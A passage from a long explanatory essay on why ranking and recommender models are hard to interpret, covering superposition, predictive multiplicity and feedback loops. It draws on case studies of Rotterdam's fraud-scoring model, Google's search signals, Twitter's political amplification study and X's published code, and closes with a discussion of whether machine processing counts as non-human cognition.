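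A model with 315 features, the number in a welfare-fraud system described below, has 49,455 pairs of features to check and more than five million triples, whereas a model with two features has only one pair. Designers can test any one combination quickly, but nobody knows beforehand which ones matter.

### Numbers without names

To test an interaction, an engineer needs names for the things that interact, and embeddings mostly don't supply them. Suppose that an embedding consists of only two numbers, while three subjects matter to the ranking. Training can't reserve a number for each subject, but it can give each subject its own direction:

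- Cycling: (1, 0)
- Cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Politics: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number now depends on all three subjects, and recognising cooking requires both numbers. A post about cooking and politics gets the sum of the pairs for those two subjects, (−1, 0). Someone who believed that the first number measures cycling would mistake this for a post aimed at people who dislike cycling.

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks call this overlap superposition. It rarely spoils a prediction, because most posts are about very few of the many possible subjects, but it keeps designers from interpreting the numbers one by one.

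Researchers can search for a particular meaning, as Faverjon and colleagues did with political leaning, but only if they think of it first. Names found in one model also don't necessarily help with the next. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (Qiu, Xu and Wang, 2026) compared 13 systems that rank drugs and proteins by how likely they are to interact. A simple formula fitted to a system's own internal coordinates recovered about six of its top ten candidates. With another system's coordinates, the formula recovered about two. Some mismatch was expected because the systems differ in design and training, but this one is large.

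### Equally good models with different reasons

Suppose engineers get past both problems and establish exactly why their model put a stranger's article above a friend's photograph. An equally accurate model might have put the photograph first, for a different reason. Here is an invented record of 100 posts that one user saw:

| Posts | Number | Liked |
|---|---|---|
| By a followed author, about cycling | 44 | 40 |
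| By a followed author, about something else | 6 | 3 |
| By a stranger, about cycling | 6 | 3 |
| By a stranger, about something else | 44 | 3 |

One model predicts that a user will like any post by an author they follow, and another predicts that the user will like any post about cycling. Each is right 87 times out of 100. If the feed contains a followed friend's holiday photograph and a stranger's article about cycling, the first model puts the photograph on top and the second puts the article on top. The user's past likes don't show which model is right, because the people this user follows post almost entirely about cycling. The models disagree on only 12 posts, and each is right about six of them.

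*Can we Agree?* (2023) describes how models that are all close to the best available may base their predictions on different sets of features, even when the predictions are similar. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. When equally good models give conflicting predictions for the same case, researchers call it predictive multiplicity, a term that *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) credits to Marx, Calmon and Ustun.

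The models don't have to be as different as my two rules. Training a neural network normally starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in random order, and it may switch off random parts of the network. A number called the seed determines these random choices. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns against treating the resulting models as interchangeable just because they are about equally accurate.

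Qiu and colleagues show how far a ranking can depend on the random seed. They trained one design repeatedly on the same data with the same objective, changing only the seed. The models did about equally well on the test data. Each model then ranked a separate catalogue of 468 molecules and 469 proteins. On average, two models shared only about two of their top ten candidates. Two random lists would share about 0.2, so the models had learned something, but most of each top ten depended on the seed. Laboratory measurements, available for part of the catalogue, showed no clear advantage for any seed. Drug catalogues differ from social media feeds, and the rankings probably varied more because this catalogue was separate from the test data.

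In the same study, two of the 13 systems, MAMMAL pKd and ADME-DTI, had on average 3.7 proteins in common in their top tens for the same drug. The overlap was still 3.7 when the researchers shuffled one system's lists so that each list belonged to some other drug. The agreement therefore doesn't show that both systems had detected something about the drug. MAMMAL pKd recommends much the same proteins whatever the drug, and ten proteins fill 87.6% of its top-ten places. Its lists still contain more active candidates than a random selection, so a ranking can be useful even when the natural explanation of it is wrong.

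The disagreement is usually smaller for people on a list. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hospital choosing which of 1,000 patients to admit to a care programme with limited places. In one set-up, they trained 997 models of nearly equal quality. Each selected a different group of patients, but any two groups overlapped heavily. A patient had about a 95% chance of getting the same outcome from two models, so switching models would change the outcome for about 50 of the 1,000. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of the qualified patients were not selected by any model, so the choice of model made no difference to them.

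*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise finds that the number of equally good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that the problem may be much milder than worst-case analysis suggests. A rough rule, which *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites, is that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. (The two rules for the feed fit this nicely. They are wrong 13 times in 100 and disagree 12 times.)

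*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* calls an outcome arbitrary if it depends on the seed, since nothing meaningful in the data decided it. Jain and colleagues reject that use of the word. They call a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, and all of these models serve those purposes equally well. That seems a fair defence of using the model, but it doesn't explain to a patient why someone else got the place.

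Evidence about recommender systems is harder to find, partly because of how researchers test them. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) criticizes most studies for reporting a single training run, although the seed can noticeably change the results. It adds that the variation from seeds and other default settings sometimes exceeds the improvement a study claims. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares lists of brands recommended by language models, measuring overlap as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either. Repeating a request to one model on the same day gave an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, and asking another provider's model gave 0.35. No one has shown those models to be equally accurate, so this finding is related to predictive multiplicity but is not the same thing.

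### Models that feed other models

Large ranking systems contain many models, and some take the outputs of others as inputs. *SetRank* (2019) describes a document-ranking model that can start from the orders produced by up to four older models, including LambdaMART. Adding LambdaMART's order improved the model's results. But a document may then rank high because LambdaMART ranked it high, so an engineer trying to explain its position has to study LambdaMART as well.

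In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google named the general problem "changing anything changes everything". Suppose that a spam model rates every video 0.2 too high, and that a ranking model trained on its ratings has learned to compensate by adding 0.2 to every video's score. The errors cancel out until the spam team fixes its model. After the fix, the ranking model still adds 0.2, so too many videos appear at the top of the feed. An engineer who looks for the cause in the ranking model will find no change there, because the spam team changed a different model.

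The principle also holds inside a single model. If engineers removed "follows the author" from the inputs in the cycling example, training would put more weight on the subject of the post, because the two often go together. So the weight of a feature depends on which other features happened to be available.

### Rankings that create their own evidence

A ranking influences what people click on, and the next version of the model trains on those clicks. Suppose two posts are equally appealing: 10% of the people who see either one click on it. The system happens to put post A first and post B second. Everyone sees A, but only half the users scroll to B. After 1,000 visits, A has 100 clicks and B has 50. A model trained on clicks per visit will rate A twice as appealing as B and rank it first by a wider margin than before.

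If someone now asks why A is on top, the engineer can truthfully answer that users click on it twice as often, but users click on it more because it's on top.

The distortion in this example is easy to remove by dividing clicks by views instead of visits. B had 50 clicks from the 500 people who saw it, which is also 10%. This works only if the company knows who saw which post, and it doesn't help with a post in 400th place that no one has seen.

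Retraining also limits how long an explanation stays valid, since an account of what last month's model did may not apply to this month's. In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) propose a way to test how recommenders behave when engineers retrain them on newer data. Their preliminary results, for three types of algorithm and data from the book site GoodReads, suggest that some types retain old patterns better while others adapt faster to new ones.

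### Positions that depend on competitors

An item's position in a ranking depends on other items' scores as well as its own, whereas a spam filter can judge an email without looking at any others. The position is one more than the number of items with higher scores. A post that scores 0.21 might be third at four in the morning and fortieth at noon, even though the post, the user and the model have not changed. Explaining why it is fortieth also requires explaining the 39 higher scores.

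How far a change in score moves an item also depends on how many other items have similar scores. Suppose the scores of 30,000 people follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding 0.02 to the score of someone in the middle moves them past about 2,400 people. Adding 0.02 to a score of 0.7 moves that person past fewer than 300. So if someone drops 2,400 places because of their age, the size of the drop depends on the other people's scores as much as on the effect of age.

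In some systems, even an item's score depends on the other items being ranked. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Bilingual Lexicon Induction* (2024) describes scoring functions that rate each item relative to all the others, so changing one item can change the scores of the rest. Phoenix's scores don't depend on the other items, but the later adjustments to X's feed do.

### Rotterdam's fraud list

A system used in Rotterdam shows how much of this opacity remains without secrecy. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for risk of fraud. Officials ranked the recipients by score, and those in the top 10% could be investigated. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the system, which the city suspended in 2021. In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the model's inner workings.

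Braun, Constantaras and colleagues write in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that nearly two years of requests to the city got them the code that trained the model, a list of the input variables with their relative importance, performance evaluations, a handbook for the city's data scientists and eventually the trained model. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts of it, and the file behind the charts turned out to contain the actual records, without names. The journalists did not get the outcomes of the investigations.

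The model has 315 inputs and consists of 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each. A person could read all of the questions, at most 4,500, and still not know what any one variable does. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republication of the WIRED story, explains that a question about gender can send men and women down different branches with different questions. A woman's score may then depend on her children and a man's on his language skills, and being male can raise one person's score and lower another's.

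Some obstacles were more mundane. Half the people in the data had the code 0 for their native language, and the city didn't know what 0 meant. Caseworkers could write comments about a person, but the model received only a 1 if there was a comment and a 0 if there wasn't, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results".

So the journalists experimented on the model to isolate the effect of gender. They made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and ran the model on both. In the original data, women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's. With everything else held equal, the gap grew to almost 0.02, so other characteristics associated with being a woman must have been lowering women's scores. The penalty was slightly smaller for women with children (0.018) than for women without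 (0.022), an interaction of the kind described above.

Other effects were larger. Changing everyone's age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. Setting everyone's Dutch to poor rather than good made them about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged.

The journalists also started with a typical 30-year-old man and changed him step by step into "Sara", an invented single mother. The list ran from low risk to high, and people past place 27,000 were at risk of investigation.

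| Change | Places moved | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 16,815 |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The unpaid bills took Sara over the line, but the other three changes may have been just as necessary to get her flagged. She ended up only 1,717 places above the line, and each of the four changes moved her further than that. If their effects simply added up, removing any one of them would have kept her off the list. The effects don't simply add up, so making the changes in a different order could have given different numbers. The places are also estimates. Rotterdam didn't release the real list, so Braun and colleagues simulated one by generating 30,000 scores from the mean and standard deviation the city gave them.

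The experiments showed how the model responds to changes, which the files alone had not shown. They could cover only a small selection of the possible combinations, and some of the invented people, such as a pensioner with a toddler, would hardly ever exist. Without the outcomes, no one could check whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often.

The experiments also could not show why training had produced these responses, though the data offer some clues. The training data included 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. The model's harsh scores for young people may therefore be based on too few cases. Rotterdam retrained the model every year on data that came partly from people whom earlier versions had selected, and partly from random checks and investigations of particular groups. About half of the people in the training data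 had broken a rule, compared with around 21% in a random sample.

### What better tools could change

Interactions and unnamed dimensions make some models harder to trace than others. A computer could test every pair of variables in a model as small as Rotterdam's. Methods for finding meanings inside neural networks may well improve, though some of what they find may have no name. Chains of models are mainly a problem of engineering discipline, and companies can reduce it by recording which version of each model produced a result and retesting the whole chain after every change.

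A company can weaken the feedback loops in a system that learns from its own users, but it can't remove them. It can show some items at random and learn from the clicks on those, much as Rotterdam's random checks revealed how unrepresentative the rest of its data was. The users who see the random items get a somewhat worse feed. A result's place in a ranking will always depend on its competitors, but a company that stores the whole list and its scores can still look up who was ahead of whom.

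Multiplicity is the hardest of the six to resolve. More data can help if it includes enough cases that distinguish the rival explanations. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) works with a procedure that turns conflicting models into accurate and consistent predictions, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses corrections that reduce disagreement at some loss of accuracy. But *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that the data is usually one of many samples someone could have collected, and that another sample would have produced a different, equally valid model.

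Averaging many models makes the ranking more stable but doesn't make the reasons for it clearer. If half the models rely on the author and half on the subject, an averaged explanation will give both some weight, though there may be no single model that uses both. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* therefore recommends that any average be reported together with how much the models' explanations differ. In the cycling example, averaging the two models would give the friend's photograph and the stranger's article the same score. That reflects the evidence accurately, but the feed still has to show one of them first, and the user's past likes don't determine which.

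## How well do engineers at search and social media companies understand their own rankings?

No company appears to have tested how well its engineers understand its rankings, say by showing them pairs of results and asking why one ranked above the other. The evidence is indirect, consisting of court exhibits, staff remarks, an experiment Twitter ran on its users, and the code X has published. Much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. The answer differs between companies, largely because Google has tried to keep most of its ranking readable and X has not.

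### Google's hand-crafted signals

The fullest insider account of Google's ranking is the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a set of notes that became an exhibit in the US antitrust case over Google's search business. Hyung-Jin Kim had worked on ranking for a long time. He spent years developing Navboost, a signal that draws on users' clicks, and he had started Google's page quality team 17 years before the call. ("Signal" is Google's word for a measurement that goes into a page's score, roughly what other engineers call a feature.)

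According to the notes, almost every signal is "hand-crafted", so engineers can analyse and adjust it. The exceptions are RankBrain and DeepRank, which the notes describe as based on large language models. Kim explains that Google wants to know what to fix if something breaks.

Engineers set most "hand-crafted" signals by regression, which finds the curve that best fits data such as page content, clicks and grades from human raters. The curve is often a sigmoid, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1. At the most manual extreme, an engineer looks at the data and picks a midpoint by eye.

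Here is an invented signal of this kind. It rates a page by how many seconds people stay on it before they return to the search results:

signal = 1 / (1 + exp(−(seconds − midpoint) / 10))

With a midpoint of 30 seconds, a 10-second stay gives a signal of 0.12, a 30-second stay gives 0.50, and a 60-second stay gives 0.95. Suppose people complain about the ranking of dictionary pages. Readers find a definition in 15 seconds and leave, so these pages get only 0.18. An engineer can lower the midpoint to 10 seconds for definition queries, which raises the signal to 0.62 without changing the signal for other queries. Kim describes adjustments like this, including some that Google made after criticism from the press and the public.

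A hand-crafted signal can still be learned from data. Engineers choose the shape of the curve, and the data usually determines its position. Because an engineer can plot the resulting curve, they can say how much that one signal contributed and predict what a change would do, as the standard for following a ranking requires.

Google combines such signals in stages. Three basic ones are anchors (links from other pages), body (the words in the document) and clicks (how long users stayed). Together they produce a score for topicality, or relevance to the query. Kim calls the way they are combined "relatively hand-crafted" too. A separate quality score estimates how trustworthy a page is, mostly regardless of the query. PageRank, the link-based measure that made Google famous, is now one input to that score.

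### How far to trust the account

Google had a reason to stress human work, because it was resisting demands to share search data with competitors. Making Google hand over data that would let others copy its rankings looks less fair the more those rankings owe to its engineers' ingenuity. Lawyers took part in the call, including one on Google's staff. Kim says of four different parts of the search engine that they took a lot of work to get right but would be easy to reverse engineer from Google's logs.

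If that is true, it fits the claim that the signals are simple curves, since anyone with enough examples can recover a simple curve. But it doesn't prove the claim, because a competitor can also imitate a neural network by training another one on its outputs, even if neither company understands how its own network works.

The lawsuit can't be the whole explanation, because Google staff were saying similar things before it began in 2020. Gary Illyes told a conference in March 2017 that he didn't expect machine learning to take over most of Google's ranking, because it is too hard to debug (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google*, 2017). He had said the same in October 2016. Google's preference for signals that engineers can repair therefore seems real and fairly old.

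Kim also contrasts Google with Microsoft, which owns the search engine Bing. He says Microsoft uses machine learning to build very complex systems that are hard to fix, and that deep learning has made this worse. This is a competitor's description, and nobody from Microsoft was on the call to respond.

A bigger gap in the account is that "almost every signal" counts the signals without showing how much each one matters. If Google's engineers could read 98 of 100 signals but the other two decided most close contests between pages, they couldn't explain those results. The notes don't give a figure for the influence of RankBrain or DeepRank.

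### RankBrain and DeepRank

Google staff have admitted that the learned parts of its ranking system are hard to understand. In November 2017 Paul Haahr, a senior ranking engineer, recommended a newspaper article about researchers who cannot explain what their algorithms have learned. He wrote that these problems were "coming up at work every day". Search Engine Roundtable recalls that he had earlier told a conference that Google doesn't fully understand RankBrain. This account is second-hand and the remark is about a decade old, but RankBrain is still at the top of Kim's 2025 list of exceptions.

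Google has also tried to make these parts more transparent with eDeepRank, which Kim describes as a system that tries to break signals from language models into components. Its existence suggests that somebody at Google found the original signals too opaque to work with. Kim didn't know much about the details, and the notes don't identify the components or include any test of whether they match what the language model computed. eDeepRank is therefore evidence that Google wanted to understand DeepRank, but only weak evidence that it does.

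Google's *Logging & Ranking*, an internal presentation and another exhibit from the same case, gives a rather different impression of the ranking as a whole. In it, an employee tells colleagues that "learning from logs is the main mechanism behind ranking". The logs record what users click, how they scroll and where they pause. The traditional systems depend on these logs, as do the learned systems RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed. The employee also says that the knowledge behind search "isn't something we create", because users bring it.

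This speaker also cheerfully admitted to a motive. The talk urged the people who run Google's logs to keep the ranking team's needs in mind. Kim had reason to play up the engineers and the presenter had reason to play up the data, but their accounts are compatible because a regression on clicks is a curve that engineers designed and that the company also learned from its users.

The presentation also shows that engineers can read the curves without knowing what users' behavior means. A log records that someone clicked, but not whether the page was any good. The ranking team therefore studies how users behaved towards a small set of results of known quality, and uses the pattern to interpret everything else. The presenter describes what this produces as statistical correlations, none of them truly reliable. For example, if a user clicks on three results, all three are probably bad, since a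 good one would have ended the search. In the invented signal above, an engineer can see that a stay of 45 seconds gives 0.82 and still not know whether the reader was interested or confused.

### Twitter's experiment

Google's engineers mainly described whether they can repair a ranking. Twitter's researchers studied whether their ranking favoured one political side. Five of the study's six authors worked at Twitter and the sixth was a paid consultant, so they had unusually good access to the code, the logs and colleagues who had built the system.

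When Twitter introduced its personalised feed in 2016, it began a years-long experiment by keeping a random 1% of all users on the old feed, which showed posts from followed accounts with the newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, nearly two million daily active accounts, with another 4% of users who had the personalised feed.

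Their measure was reach, the number of people who encountered at least one post from a given set. A post counted if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Amplification compares the reach in the two groups:

amplification = (share of the personalised group reached ÷ share of the control group reached) − 1

If a party's posts reach 3% of the control group and 6% of the personalised group, the amplification is 100%. If they reach equal shares of both groups, it is 0%.

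The researchers collected 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. (Some legislators had more than one account.) They then measured the reach of these accounts' posts within each country from April to mid-August 2020. Personalisation amplified every party they compared, in some cases by more than 200%. In every country except Germany, it amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada and the UK:

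| Country | Party | Amplification | Reach compared with the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals | 43% | 1.43 times |
| Canada | Conservatives | 167% | 2.67 times |
| UK | Labour | 112% | 2.12 times |
| UK | Conservatives | 176% | 2.76 times |

The feed didn't simply favour whoever was in power, since the Conservatives governed in the UK but were in opposition in Canada, and leaving out top government officials made little difference. It also generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones in the same country.

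The results for news were weaker. The researchers used two sets of bias ratings for US media, one of which covered about 100 million posts linking to 6.3 million articles. Right-leaning sources got only slightly more amplification than left-leaning ones, and part of the pattern depended on which ratings they used. Fox News got more amplification than other outlets in its category, while Breitbart got less.

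Individual politicians complicate the picture further. Some had amplification of up to 400%, and others reached fewer people than they would have in a chronological feed. But the researchers found no statistically significant link between a politician's party and that politician's own amplification. It seems odd that a party could gain when its members, taken one by one, do not gain more than their opponents. Huszár and colleagues point to overlapping audiences, and a made-up case shows how that can work. Two parties have two politicians each, and there are 100 users in each group:

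| | Reached in chronological feed | Reached in personalised feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four politicians | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| Party A together, no shared audience | 20 | 40 | 100% |
| Party B together, 15 users see both in the personalised feed | 20 | 25 | 25% |

All four politicians get the same boost, but party A's two reach different people, while party B's two reach mostly the same people. Even with perfect tools, an engineer who inspected the scores of individual posts could miss an advantage like party A's.

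People in the control group saw posts that others had found through the personalised feed and then shared. This made the groups more alike, so the researchers think the true effects are probably larger than the measured ones. Twitter had also used comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking over the years, so the experiment had partly shaped the ranking whose effects it measured.

### The question Twitter left open

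When Twitter announced the results, it said that the study identified what was happening and that establishing why was "a significantly more difficult question". The post, which Research Live (2021) attributes to Rumman Chowdhury and Luca Belli, called for a root-cause analysis. Chowdhury headed META, Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability. She said the next step was to find out whether the cause was unintended bias in the model or what and how people tweet (TNW, 2021).

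The designers knew a good deal about their own algorithm. The study describes neural networks that predicted likes, replies and retweets from named inputs, such as a post's topic, whether it had an image, and how often the user had engaged with its author before. But the designers couldn't explain how all this combined with millions of people's behaviour to give one side an advantage. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* relates a comparison that Chowdhury made with computer security. Once investigators find where an attacker got in, they can usually work out why the system was vulnerable, but finding a bias often reveals little about what created it.

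Outsiders soon suggested explanations. The Washington Post's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021) presented original research which found that conservative politicians were more often "ratioed", meaning that a post attracts far more replies than likes, usually because people are making fun of it. A system that predicts engagement might well show such a post to more people because of the mocking replies.

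This hypothesis also shows why Chowdhury's two options are hard to separate in a model that learns from interactions. Twitter had said that amplification is a problem when it comes from how the algorithm is built and not from how people interact with it. If the hypothesis is right, the amplification came from both, because users supplied the mockery and engineers decided that a reply counts in a post's favour.

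Twitter could have tested the idea by, for example, ranking the same posts again without predicted replies and checking whether the gap between the parties narrowed. If it did, it never published the result. ForkLog reports that META had paused its work before Elon Musk bought the company, and that Chowdhury spoke of an instruction not to rock the boat. She also mentioned new research by the team into political bias. The company laid off the team in November 2022, soon after the purchase. Joan Deitchman, one of its managers, wrote that "the team that was studying algorithmic amplification" was gone, in a post that Gizmodo (2022) quotes. No root-cause analysis appears to have been published since.

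The study is good evidence that Twitter's staff did not know why their ranking favoured the right, but they had only started looking, so it is much weaker evidence that they could not have found out.

Researchers without access to Twitter have still had to measure what its ranking does, not why. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used data from people's feeds after Musk bought the company but before it was renamed X, and again found that right-leaning accounts got more exposure. The paper also notes that former Twitter scientists and others have argued that an algorithm's effects are deceptively hard to measure, because the algorithm learns from the same preferences that researchers want to separate from its effects. Some researchers try to get around this with pairs of automated accounts, using one as a baseline for how a user would have behaved.

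### What outsiders can learn from X's code

Musk has published the ranking code several times. This seems like a way to let others study the question, but experts have mostly been unimpressed.

When Twitter released its ranking code in 2023, people seized on a label that read "author_is_republican". Several observers pointed out that the code didn't show how the company used the label (Fortune, 2023). The release did include the weights given to different kinds of engagement. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75. The January 2026 release left out the weights "for security reasons", along with the training data and the trained model.

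In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code X had released a "redacted" version of its algorithm. He thinks the release creates a pretence that outsiders could use the code for auditing or oversight. He also dismissed the advice users were taking from it, such as to post more video or stick to one subject, because nobody could draw those conclusions from what X had released. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, complained that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model the code needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted most to see the training data, since a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever the code looks like.

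In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Leibniz-HBI) argued that the older code openly revealed preferences for Musk's posts and for Republicans, while any such preference now sits inside the trained model, where no reader of the code can see it. He is right about the trained model, but his claim about the older code seems too strong for "author_is_republican", because the code didn't show what that label was for. Still, readers who saw the label at least knew what to ask about, and Phoenix, the neural network that now scores the posts, has no equivalent. Wiedemann also believes that the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. That may be true, but it is a prediction he had no way to test.

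The August release addressed the complaint about the weights, and Antipov thinks the feed is no longer an almost complete black box. The real Phoenix model's parameters and training data are still missing.

Training a copy of Phoenix with X's code wouldn't show how X's own model ranks posts, because an equally accurate copy could rank them differently and for different reasons. A researcher who found a political slant in the copy would learn something about the design but still wouldn't know whether X's model has the same slant.

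Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is what X runs. In July 2026 Musk promised to open all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). A month later X still held some of its code back. Business Standard describes an outside review of the August release, but that review covered the code and not what runs on the servers. PPC Land (2026) quotes Musk's promise in January of an update every four weeks, but the next two large updates took about 16 and 13 weeks.

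The opacity described so far affects outsiders and is mostly secrecy, which X could end by publishing more files. How much X's own engineers understand is harder to establish. Thickstun thinks that decisions are moving "out of view or understanding of even the internal engineers", because neural networks now make so many of them. This is a reasonable inference from the design, but Thickstun is an outsider, and no engineer at X seems to have said publicly how much they can explain.

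The change may also be smaller than it looks. Lazzaroni told Engadget that the old system scored posts by counting actual likes and shares, whereas the new one predicts what a user will like. But Huszár and colleagues describe Twitter neural networks that were already predicting likes and replies in 2020. Those networks did, however, use named inputs that Phoenix no longer has.

### Which parts, which questions and whose choice

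"Even the designers cannot follow it" is therefore false of most of Google's signals, if Kim's account is right, and of the weighted sum at X. It is broadly true of Phoenix, and probably of RankBrain and DeepRank. It also depends on what one asks the designers:

| Question | A plotted curve | A large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen to this score if one input changed? | Read it off the curve | Run the model again |
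| Why does the input have that effect? | Look at the data behind the curve | Often no clear answer |
| How can an engineer correct a bad result? | Move the curve | Retrain the model, or adjust the rules around it |
| Why does one group gain across millions of feeds? | Run experiments and study the users | Run experiments and study the users |

The last row is the same for both because Twitter couldn't have learned from a readable formula whom people enjoy mocking. To find that out, engineers have to do social science, with a control group and probably some interviews. Much of the difficulty comes from not understanding users, though descriptions of opaque algorithms tend to attribute it to not understanding the algorithm.

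The other rows depend a good deal on companies' choices. According to Kim, Google spends years of engineering work on making its signals readable. The topicality score was in constant development until about 2020, and Google considers the effort worthwhile because its engineers can repair what they can read. X gave up hand-engineered inputs and accepted a model that its engineers mostly have to study by experiment. It hasn't shown publicly how much this improved the feed, so outsiders can't judge whether the change was worthwhile.

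Google made the same trade on a smaller scale when it added RankBrain and DeepRank to its ranking, presumably because they improved the results. That suggests some limit to what hand-crafting can achieve, although the notes don't include an estimate of how much worse the results would be without them. There is hardly any evidence of this quality for the companies in between. The only evidence on Bing is a rival's criticism, and the engineers behind most other large feeds have never had to explain their rankings in a court exhibit.

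## In what sense is this cognition unlike human thought?

Some philosophers and sociologists think that networks such as Phoenix are hard to explain because the processing inside them is a kind of cognition, but not a human kind. This would be non-anthropomorphic cognition, meaning information processing that deserves the name although it is neither modelled on human thinking nor similar to it. People who say that machines "think differently" may be making any of three claims:

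- *Different method.* The designers did not build the procedure to imitate how a person reasons.
- *Missing concepts.* The procedure sorts things by distinctions for which people currently have no concepts.
- *Untranslatability.* People could not acquire those concepts even in principle, however long they studied the system.

Nearly all software uses a different method from the one a person would use. A computer normally multiplies in binary, while people usually multiply in decimal, but its answers don't seem alien because multiplication is a human concept.

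A concept can be missing without being untranslatable. For example, people might know about weight and volume but never have thought of density, and have a machine that sorts objects by whether they float.

| Object | Weight (kg) | Volume (litres) | Floats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cork | 0.005 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Pebble | 0.05 | 0.02 | No |
| Anchor | 20 | 2.5 | No |
| Log | 60 | 100 | Yes |

No weight cut-off predicts which objects float, since the lightest and heaviest both do. Volume doesn't work either, because the cork and the pebble are the same size. To these people, the machine's procedure would look like a long list of exceptions. But they could learn the concept they lack, weight divided by volume, in an afternoon. They could then state the rule as a single comparison, that anything below about 1 kg per litre floats.

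A design document can be enough to show that a system uses a different method from people. To show that it uses concepts people lack, someone has to look inside the model and compare what they find with what people already know. To show that those concepts can't be translated into human terms, someone has to argue that no amount of looking would make them understandable.

### Ordering without understanding

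In *Artificial Communication*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2022) bases her theory on the difference in method between algorithms and human thought. She argues that algorithms became capable because their designers gave up on reproducing human intelligence, just as people managed to fly once they gave up on machines with flapping wings. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (Esposito 2025) gives the example of machine translation, which began to work well after programmers stopped teaching computers grammar. Current programs look for regularities in huge collections of multilingual text, and programmers don't need to know Chinese to build one that translates it.

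Her main example from ranking is Google's PageRank, which Esposito (2017), in *Artificial Communication?*, describes as completely disregarding what pages say. A page ranks high if the pages that link to it rank high. That sounds circular, but the numbers can still settle. Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. In a simplified version of the formula, a page's rank is the sum of what it receives from the pages linking to it, and each of those divides its own rank equally among its links:

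- A = C
- B = A/2
- C = A/2 + B

Suppose page A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. In a simplified version of PageRank where the ranks add up to 1, A and C get 0.4 each and B gets 0.2. A and B have one incoming link each, but A receives all of C's rank, while B receives only half of A's. The calculation would be the same if the pages were about cats or tax law. The algorithm doesn't need to understand the pages, because its information comes from the people who decided what to link to.

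Esposito compares this with the lists of plants, professions and parts of the body that scribes compiled in ancient Mesopotamia, at first in no particular order. Someone who later looked down a column could notice similarities and form a category, so understanding came after the list. She also distinguishes ratings, which assess each item separately, from rankings, which compare items and draw attention away from their individual qualities. Phoenix's predictions for each post are something like ratings, but the user sees only the order.

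Esposito thinks that if no understanding is involved, "communication" describes these systems better than "intelligence". She takes her concept of communication from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who defined it from the receiver's side. If someone waves away a fly and a passer-by takes the gesture for a goodbye, communication has happened, whatever the person waving had in mind. On this definition, a partner without thoughts can take part in communication.

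A communication partner's response has to depend on who is asking, and it has to be one that could have been different. A watch doesn't qualify, because it shows everyone the same time. Search engines and feeds meet this condition by drawing on the behaviour of other users. Someone who opens X sees what thousands of strangers liked and shared, adapted to that person. Esposito (2017) calls the result "virtual double contingency", because the user's choices respond to other people's choices, but only through the machine. She leaves open whether sociologists should extend the word "communication" to cover it or find another word.

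This is a good description of a feed. It directs attention to the people whose behaviour the ranking passes on, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether Phoenix is intelligent. But it leaves open what Phoenix has learned from that behaviour.

Esposito holds that algorithms calculate without abstracting. An image system can pick out cats, she says, without having a concept of a cat. If so, the system has no alien concepts because it has no concepts at all. This seems too strong. In the recommender that Faverjon and colleagues trained, users' positions reflected their political leaning independently of age and gender. Keeping one property constant in a representation while many others vary is at least part of what people mean by abstraction.

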